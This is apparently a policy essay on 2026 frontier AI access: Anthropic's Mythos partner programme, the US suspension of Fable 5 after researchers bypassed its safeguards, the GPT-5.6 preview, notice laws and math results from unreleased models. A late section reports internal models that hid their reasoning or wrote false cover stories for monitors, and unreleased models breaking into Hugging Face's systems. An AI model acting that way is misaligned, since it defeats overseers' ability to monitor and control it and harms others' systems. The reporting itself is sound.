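| Group | First use of a Mythos-class model | Days before Fable 5 (9 June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff | 24 February | 105 |
| Many of the first partners | Several weeks before 7 April | More than 63 |
| Other initial organisations | By 7 April | At least 63 |
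| The roughly 150 added in June | 2 June or later | 7 at most |
| The public | 9 June, with safeguards | 0 |

A water company that joined in June had at most a week before the public version, Fable 5, came out. The release did not end the company's head start, because the classifiers were meant to keep attackers from using the same capabilities. The company would lose that advantage when attackers could get a similar model elsewhere or get around the classifiers.

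In its June announcement, Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. OpenAI had come close before that forecast. AISI tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. On 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed it in 2 of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). A newer version of Mythos Preview later completed it in 6 of 10, so Anthropic regained some of its lead.

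Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out on 16 July, 100 days after the Mythos announcement, and Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study with AISI's American counterpart, found that K3 completed the same simulation in one of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 17 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6 and 22 for the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested. In a separate test, where models tried to turn known browser flaws into attacks, K3 never gained full control in 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in about 20. K3 was therefore much closer to Anthropic's previous model than to Mythos Preview, but its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

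Anthropic's forecast, whose range began in December 2026, was much too slow for OpenAI, which needed weeks, but it looks more reasonable for the wider industry. Four publicly released closed-weight models had completed the simulation by August, although some of these may have been Anthropic's own. In AISI's 2026 tests, models with downloadable weights were four to five months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months in 2025. A four-to-five-month gap would have brought a downloadable equivalent of Mythos Preview in August or September. K3 had fallen short in July, and AISI warned that the earlier gap might not hold for a jump this large.

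The first partners could do a great deal in weeks or months because they could patch their own code the day they found a flaw. Open-source maintainers nominally had the same lead time, but most first had to wait for a flaw to be reported to them. Even a patched flaw remains dangerous for users who have not installed the patch.

### Warnings before April

Specialists had good reason to expect a model that could attack software, but much less reason to expect one as strong as Mythos Preview in April. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first OpenAI model that the company rated "high" for cyber capability. Opus 4.6, released the same week, could find previously unknown flaws in software already in use. Anthropic had also caught a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, its programming tool, in a campaign against about 30 organisations. Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's skill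 to its general ability to write code and reason, which had been improving in public for years, rather than to a special training programme.

AISI had tried to measure the trend by estimating, for each model, the length of task, in human working time, that the model could complete 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing 2.8-fold in a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth in a year, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

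Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded both trends. AISI's figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, was 16 minutes. That figure would grow to about 28 minutes by April 2026 at the slower rate and about 40 at the faster one. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, and each task would take an expert at least eight hours. Six tasks are too few for a precise estimate, and Sonnet 4.5 may have been slightly below the trend, but neither could explain most of the gap. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a similar jump on another test, where every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025 and the first closed models succeeded within months.

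AISI's simulated network had no staff watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company. The first version it tested also failed on a second network, which imitated industrial equipment, but a newer version completed that one in 3 of 10 attempts. As with GPT-4's early testers, anyone who relied on the first result would have underestimated the model that partners later used.

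### Who chose, and who had to wait

In April 2026, *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay by the security specialist Bruce Schneier and David Lie in Schneier on Security, credited Anthropic with restraint but objected that a private company was deciding alone which infrastructure got protection first. The essay warned that if Anthropic overlooked the software in a hospital or power grid, people who had no say in the choice would suffer. Anthropic partly accepted this point, suggesting in its announcement that an independent body with members from business and government might eventually be best suited to such work.

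At the end of April, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to 120 companies, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). The Journal gave a shortage of computing power as the reason. Anthropic denied any shortage and said it was discussing new members with the government (Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026)). The June expansion followed about a month later. The government's involvement brought some public oversight to the choice of partners, though from only one country, and may have shortened the head start of the organisations that had to wait.

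European institutions had less influence. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. In late May, European Commission officials planned to visit the company to ask for access for the bloc (Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026)). Germany's central bank wanted access so that European banks could test their defences properly. The Swiss financial regulator feared that immediate, broad access would endanger banks, according to the business site CCStartup. Both concerns are reasonable, because a bank without the model cannot check what an attacker might find, and each additional user adds an account that somebody could steal or misuse.

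The choice of large companies is easier to defend. A patch from Apple or Microsoft protects a great many people, and those companies have the staff to write it. Schneier and Lie agreed that it was sensible to start there, but they worried about medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking software. They expected the model to be weaker on such unfamiliar code when working alone, and thought an attacker who knew the field could make up for that weakness. They therefore wanted access for academics and specialists, such as those who work on heart-device security. The June expansion added healthcare and utilities, eight weeks after the first partners got access.

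In October Anthropic replaced the partner list with something closer to an application process. Security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access, and existing Glasswing members moved to the "Specialized Access" level. Applicants need a paid account, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Small organisations can now apply without waiting for Anthropic to approach them, though Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

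Critics also saw the announcement as marketing. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier called it "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He and Lie had already pointed out that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, public models. This is good evidence that attackers could already do some of this work, but weaker evidence that the models are equal, because finding an unknown flaw is harder than finding one already described. Results from AISI, which has no stake in Anthropic's sales, support the claim of a real advance, at least in carrying out attacks.

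Anthropic benefited from the attention. The leaked files included plans for a retreat where European chief executives would try unreleased Claude features, and the partners were also potential customers. Independent figures are more important because of this commercial motive, though the motive does not make the danger false. In April, Schneier and Lie complained that Anthropic had published its successes without the rate of false alarms. By May, Anthropic had published the share of reviewed findings that were real, which answered part of the complaint. Outsiders still could not examine most of the flaws, because publishing them before they were patched would have helped attackers.

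Anthropic's announcement may also have encouraged attackers by showing them what a model could do, as press coverage of GPT-2 seems to have done on a small scale. Skilled attackers probably learned little, since state-sponsored hackers were already using Claude. Less skilled ones may have learned more, but Anthropic withheld the model and the details of unpatched flaws. But many defenders needed the publicity, because Anthropic could give access to only a small fraction of them. Anthropic reported that Glasswing had led many organisations outside the programme to start checking their code with publicly available models.

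## Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in June 2026: notice to governments before the public

Anthropic chose Project Glasswing's first partners by itself, but in June 2026 the American government helped decide who could use two new models. It ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5, which was already public, and two weeks later it asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Officials had some knowledge of both models before launch, so the government had advance notice that most users did not.

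### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, the less restricted version for Glasswing partners. At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, the US government ordered it by letter to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on its own staff. An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described this as the first known use of those powers against a particular frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time.

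American users were allowed to keep using both models, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig warned that companies that had built Fable 5 into their products through the API could lose service even if all their staff were American.

The government gave little public explanation, so most of what outsiders know of its reasons comes from Anthropic. The letter cited national security without details. Officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws. It added that no developer could make safeguards perfect, so applying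 this standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

Officials had some grounds for acting quickly. Fable 5's safety depended on its safeguards, which Anthropic had not considered ready for general access a week before launch. Nobody could have known within hours how serious the reported weakness was. But these reasons support a short pause for testing better than they support a rule based on nationality, which would have left American criminals free to use the model.

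On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to the company that their talks had made "significant progress", according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. The order had been entirely about access by foreigners, and Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* noted that it was unclear what, if anything, Anthropic had changed about that access.

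Anthropic had changed the safeguards. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it announced a new classifier that blocked the reported method almost every time but also blocked harmless requests more often. It also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the original danger was probably small, but this is Anthropic's account of CAISI's opinion, published just after the company settled the dispute.

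Early notice did not prevent any of this. In the weeks before launch, the American government, Britain's AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards. But they had no agreed scale for judging how bad a weakness had to be before a government should step in. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a weakness by how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easy it is to find.

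### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House's cybersecurity and science offices had asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners at first. It was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. Officials cited security and were still working out how to test new models.

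OpenAI began the preview the next day with about 20 partners. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes them as organisations "whose participation has been shared with the government", but Altman told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026).

OpenAI's own results gave the government some reason for caution. On one test of writing cyberattacks, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three versions, did about as well as Claude Mythos Preview while producing a third as much text. But when OpenAI tried it on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and did not build a complete working attack unaided. OpenAI rated the model below "Critical", the top level of cyber risk in its safety policy.

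OpenAI had planned to release the model to everyone on 26 June. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the order against Anthropic two weeks earlier made the request hard to refuse. That is plausible, because OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its best product overnight. OpenAI said it agreed because a short preview was the surest way to reach a broad release within weeks.

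CAISI tested GPT-5.6 during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after its partners got access. Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not describe them, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the review made the model safer or only delayed its release.

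The restriction also gave the public advance notice, though nobody seems to have intended this. OpenAI published test results, prices and a system card on the first day of the preview, so anyone could read about GPT-5.6 nearly two weeks before they could use it. Most of the results concerned programming, biology and cybersecurity, and OpenAI did not announce the release date until 7 July. Still, a university that wanted to review its AI rules for the autumn knew that a stronger model was a few weeks away.

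### What the executive order asks of developers

On 2 June, before either episode, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of models' skill at cyberattacks and a voluntary arrangement with developers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are skilled enough to count as "covered frontier models".

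A participating developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access "for a period of up to 30 days" before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. Under the order, this period ends when the partners get the model, although press reports usually describe it as 30 days before release. If partners had the model for two weeks before the public, the government could have it for up to 44 days before the public. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered the government two days would still comply.

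The order binds agencies, not developers. Under one clause, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory system of licences or permits for releasing them. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, says the action against Anthropic ten days later starkly contradicts that clause. The legal conflict is less clear, because the clause limits only what that section can authorise, and the Commerce Department relied on export controls. The distinction probably won't reassure a company deciding whether to volunteer.

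The administration finished the voluntary framework by early August but did not publish it. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the order makes the test and the threshold for covered models secret but does not classify the framework itself. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished in September. There is a case for hiding the test questions, because publishing them could help attackers or let developers prepare their models for the test. There seems to be less reason to hide how partners are chosen or what the government may do with a model while it has one.

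Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed models and that officials told companies to submit versions as close to launch as possible. Tests are more accurate when the version tested is close to the one released. Early testers of both GPT-4 and Mythos Preview, for example, had weaker models than the ones that followed. But late testing leaves developers less time to fix any problems found. Smaller labs and makers of open models fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

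### Other duties to give notice

The executive order is one of several arrangements under which developers tell others about a model. These arrangements differ most in whether the public learns anything and whether anyone can stop the release. The last three rows of the table are proposals that had not become law by 4 December 2026.

| Arrangement | Who learns what | When | Power to stop a release |
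|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | Federal agencies get access to covered models | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners | None |
| CAISI testing agreements | CAISI gets models to test | Before broad release | None |
| California's SB 53 | The public gets a safety framework and a report on each new model; the state gets reports of serious incidents | Model report by the day of release; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None; fines of up to $1 million per violation |
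| New York's RAISE Act | The public gets safety information; the state gets reports of serious incidents | Incidents within 72 hours | None; fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The European Commission learns that a very large model exists, then gets a safety report | First notice within two weeks of the developer knowing the model will pass a size threshold; report around launch | No approval needed, but the Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |
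| FRONTIER Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department gets evaluations | Under the regulator's evaluation programme | Government could block dangerous models |
| SAFE AI Act | The same kind of regulator gets evaluations, safety frameworks and incident reports | Before wide use and afterwards | Emergency power over dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | The same kind of regulator decides on each advanced model | Before release | No release without approval |

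CAISI's agreements are the oldest American arrangements. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, test major models before release. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic further promised that when a model significantly advances abilities that matter to national security, it will give officials early access to the model and its safeguards and assign staff to help with the tests. It will also send the government its reports on misuse before publishing them. These promises come from one company and set no fixed number of days' notice.

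The state laws rely mainly on publication. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus, across otherwise divided governments, that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks, which explain how they will look for and respond to severe risks. California's law has been in force since January 2026. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state's legislature first passed a version that banned the release of any model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the ban was dropped in negotiations with the governor.

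The European Union can learn of a model earliest. Under its AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will use more than 10^25 calculations. Developers plan their computing long in advance, so this notice could arrive before training has finished and many months before release. The notice gives the model's scale but not its capabilities, which the developer does not yet fully know. The code of practice for general-purpose models sets out how developers can meet the Act's safety duties, including through a detailed report to the Commission. Signing the code is optional, but the Act binds developers that do not sign. The Commission could not enforce these rules until August 2026, after both June episodes.

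Opinion in Congress moved quickly towards stronger powers. The Great American AI Act, a June draft, would have overridden for three years state laws on developing AI models, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (Future of Privacy Forum). In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act as part of the same effort (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). By 20 November, Trahan had revised it so that federal rules would be a minimum that states could exceed, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The same week, California unveiled proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside labs.

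*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three federal proposals. FRONTIER is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Its sponsors say the power to stop a model is for "serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest and would require a licence for every advanced model. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing. The White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

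### Whether governments should hear first

A government can do more with early notice than almost anyone else. It can order its own agencies to install patches, warn power companies, and compare a model's abilities with classified information about foreign attackers. Its testers also have no product to sell. In Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026), Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed giving the government access before the public and asked Congress to make that access mandatory.

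In June, government intervention was less disruptive before a release than after one. The government cut off Fable 5 after Anthropic had deployed it to hundreds of millions of people, some of whom had already built it into their work. The delay to GPT-5.6 came before launch, so people waited 13 days for a model they had never had. An earlier review might still not have caught the problem with Fable 5, since the government had helped test its safeguards and it was Amazon's researchers who found the weakness.

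OpenAI objected to making the GPT-5.6 process "the long-term default" because it "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners". OpenAI loses sales when it has to wait, but its point about defenders is a good one. About 20 organisations had GPT-5.6 during the preview, whereas Glasswing had grown to roughly 200, so a process meant to improve security left most defenders without the model. The thirteen-day delay probably did little harm. Delaying every new model that long, or longer as officials fell behind, would be more serious, particularly for foreign hospitals and banks whose governments have no say in the choice of partners.

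OpenAI was willing to give governments notice. It had shown officials the model and its plans before the preview, and wanted a repeatable process for later releases. Anthropic went further and supported a legal power to block unsafe releases, provided the process was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Both companies objected to officials choosing customers or withdrawing a product under rules that nobody outside government could read.

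The Center for American Progress warns that under such rules a president could approve early access for one political party and not the other, or hold back a company's model while allowing the release of a competitor's in which his family had invested. It has no evidence that either has happened. It also cites the Defense Department's long legal fight with Anthropic as a reason to doubt the government's motives in June. The restriction on OpenAI two weeks later is evidence against simple retaliation, and the centre accepts that another administration might have acted similarly over Mythos. But because the framework is secret, outsiders have no good way to determine the government's motives. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly argues for relying on verifiable evidence over faith in institutions.

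Governments can test models early without having the power to block releases, and the case for early testing is stronger. Testing by CAISI adds little delay if it runs while the developer is finishing its own checks. The government still needs some power to act on the rare model that fails badly. Without a law written for that purpose, it used export controls, which could not distinguish dangerous users from foreign ones. An emergency power like the one in the SAFE AI Act would fill that gap without holding up every release. A licensing requirement would catch more dangerous models, but only if the tests before release are good enough to find the danger, and the testing of Fable 5 is not encouraging on that point. Either the emergency power or a licensing requirement would need published criteria and a right of appeal to a court, which the Center for American Progress also recommends.

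### What schools and the public are owed

No current rule gives schools advance notice of a model. The executive order names "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" among those the government should help to get defensive tools, possibly including covered models. It also names state and local authorities, so a public school district might qualify. But the help is for protecting computer systems, so it could reach a district's network administrator long before it reached any teacher who assigns essays.

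California's law does somewhat more for the public, because it requires the developer to publish its report on a new model, not just send it to officials. But the developer may publish on the day of release, so the public may get no advance notice. The report must include the model's intended uses, but its account of risk concerns catastrophes, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The European code focuses on comparably severe dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A model could make take-home essays useless for assessment across a whole country and still fall far short of both standards.

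These laws were written for emergencies, so it would be unreasonable to expect a state's emergency office to warn teachers about a model's effect on homework. A small addition could still help. When a government review begins, the developer could publish the model's name, the earliest likely release date and a short account of its general abilities, much as Project Zero names a product within a week of reporting a flaw in it. Attackers would learn very little from this, but competitors would learn something, which is probably the main reason developers would resist. However, OpenAI disclosed far more than this on 26 June and still launched GPT-5.6 successfully.

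Thirty or forty days' notice in July would let a university department check its autumn assignments against the partners' published results, or ask a partner to try a few of the assignments. It would be of almost no use to an examination board with two-year courses.

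## Results from unreleased models, 2025 to 2026: disclosure without access

When OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 in June 2026, the public could read its test results 13 days before they could use the model. Labs have also announced a model's results months before outsiders could use a comparable model, or when no release was expected. Most of these announcements concern mathematics, because a specialist can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it.

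### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which school pupils write full proofs for six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours. On 19 July 2025 Alexander Wei, a researcher at OpenAI, announced on X that an experimental model had solved five of that year's problems under the same time limits, without the internet or other tools. It scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. OpenAI published the proofs, which three former IMO medallists had graded for the company. Two days later Google DeepMind announced the same score for a version of its Gemini Deep Think model, graded by the IMO's own coordinators.

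Critics accused OpenAI of taking attention from the pupils. Harmonic, a start-up that had also entered a model, said the IMO's board had asked the participating companies to hold their results until 28 July. OpenAI's Noam Brown replied that the company had spoken to one organiser, who asked it only to wait until after the award ceremony, and that it had done so. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said his company had respected the board's request and then received permission to announce early. These accounts can all be true, because OpenAI had not joined the IMO's formal arrangement with the other companies. For outsiders, the grading mattered more than the two-day gap between the announcements, because only Google's score came from graders the company had not chosen.

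Wei also said that GPT-5 was coming soon but was a different model, and that OpenAI did not plan to release anything this good at mathematics for several months. This was better notice than teachers had of ChatGPT, because Wei named an ability and gave a rough earliest date for its release.

Other companies released their systems to the public first. On 1 August, Google released a faster version of Deep Think to subscribers paying $250 a month. In Google's tests, this version reached only bronze level on the same problems. Google gave the gold-medal version to a few mathematicians. On 27 November, 131 days after Wei's announcement, DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeekMath-V2, which also reached gold level on the 2025 problems. Wei's "several months" was therefore about right as an estimate of when the public would get a gold-level model, though OpenAI was describing only its own plans.

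Some of the ability was already available to people who knew how to get it. MathArena, a project that tests models on new competition problems, found that the publicly available Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13 points out of 42, well short of a bronze medal. Yichen Huang and Lin Yang then had the same model write proofs and repeatedly check and correct them. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*, they reported solving five of the six problems, at first with a general hint, such as to try induction, on two of them.

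In 2022 the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky put the probability of an AI winning the gold medal by 2025 at about 8 per cent and more than 16 per cent, respectively. By July 2025 specialists had much less reason to be surprised, because Google's systems had come within one point of gold the year before.

### From ten problems to 722 manuscripts

Outsiders can check a proof, but few have the expertise, and checking takes time. In October 2025, OpenAI staff promoted claims of mathematical breakthroughs by GPT-5 and faced a backlash, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* recalls. The claims concerned open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, explained that GPT-5 had found published solutions he had not known about.

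In early 2026, eleven mathematicians set a fairer test called First Proof. They took ten unpublished problems from their own research and gave AI systems a week to solve them. OpenAI tried an internal model on all ten. The company first claimed six solutions and then withdrew one, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

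The results soon became much stronger. On 20 May OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had disproved Erdős's conjecture on the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had worked on the problem for nearly 80 years, and OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from an internal version of Astra, which OpenAI called "our next major model". Finding the ten results would have cost about $200 each at the prices OpenAI charged for its Sol model.

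The model also wrote each of these ten arguments in Lean, a programming language for proofs. A small program checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results, so nobody has to trust the model's reasoning. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, but that is usually far less work than reading the proof. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported in early September that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, about five weeks after the ten results. The results therefore gave readers about five weeks' notice of a particular model and showed what it could do in one field.

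On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by another unreleased model, containing solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, most with a single prompt. About 45 per cent of the papers, or roughly 325, came with Lean code, according to the Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics. That leaves nearly 400 for people to read. The three withdrawals are weak evidence of how many errors those papers contain, because no one could have read them all in a day.

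The most informative figure was the number of problems attempted, about 4,000, which meant the model had made progress on roughly 9 per cent, mostly without expert guidance. A list of 372 successes alone could have come from an enormous number of attempts, or from experts guiding the model through each problem. Readers could infer that a mathematician with the same access would often get something useful from one request, but not how the model would do on a legal brief or a history essay, or when they might be able to use it themselves. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview had disclosed far more about a model that most people also couldn't use.

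Later that month Anthropic published a result from an internal Claude model. A 3-SAT problem asks whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that every three-variable clause is true. Trying every combination of n variables takes 2^n steps. Researchers had long assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it with a method whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. The notation does not specify how large n must be before the method is faster in practice. The model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

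OpenAI released its own refutation on 26 October, with a proof checked in Lean. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow noted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Mathematicians lost little in this respect by lacking access to either model, because anyone can use a published proof even if the lab doesn't release the model that produced it. The two refutations also showed outsiders that at least two labs had unreleased models of this strength, so the result would not have stayed unknown for long if one lab had held back.

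### Staff who doubt their models can be released

In these cases readers could assume that a similar model would reach them eventually. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, cast doubt on this by reporting that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The models had been difficult or impossible to contain in some internal tests. Some had hidden their reasoning or written a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

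Mills relied on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates, inside and outside the companies. *Staff at Anthropic and Open AI sound alarm on advanced models* (Farrell, 2026) describes them as anonymous. That is a large number of sources for such a story, but worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter, and Mills did not say how many sources were at each company or how many held each view. "Many" could therefore mean a small minority of the staff.

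In the replies Mills quoted, neither company denied having stronger models. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security. Its spokesperson added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Events earlier in the year support that remark, since unreleased OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

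Ten days later, Anthropic published its own measurements, which are better evidence that stronger models exist. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that they include three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and that the November model is well ahead of Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. The measurements confirm the gap in ability, but they cannot confirm that the models are too dangerous to release.

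If labs do keep their best models internal, an announcement will no longer signal an upcoming release. Mills reports that under one idea being discussed, companies would offer outsiders specific products for science or business but keep the underlying model to themselves. Universities would then see the model's discoveries before their students could use it for coursework. The DeepSeek case suggests this arrangement might not last. If another developer reaches the same level and publishes the weights, students will get the capability regardless of what OpenAI and Anthropic decide.

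### Perplexity as a shared measure

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree in advance on common limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that the proposal did not specify the first limit, who would check that labs complied, or what would happen to a lab that didn't.

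Their suggested measure is perplexity, which Pachocki had proposed eight days earlier. The published figures are log-perplexities, another name for a base model's loss, so a lower value means better prediction. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has outlasted many benchmarks that models now solve almost completely. Training compute is a poor substitute. 机器之心 also reports a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 calculations in training.

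杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, lists the abilities that Pachocki matched with each level. The middle column below converts each figure into the number of equally likely tokens the model effectively chooses between, assuming natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Equally likely tokens | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
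| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.2 | Major advances in cybersecurity and higher mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | Solutions to long-standing open problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | New abilities that nobody yet has tests for |

Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's curve, which goes back to the first Claude in 2023. Each company measures its models on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the two curves fall but not their heights. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but a poor limit on its own, because it leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning and because a developer can change the number by changing how it trains or tests the model. A limit would also push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to improve a model. Even between closely related models, loss can leave out large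 gains. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of overall ability, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Kaplan would add measures of overall ability, of how well models evade monitoring, and of how much they speed up AI research.

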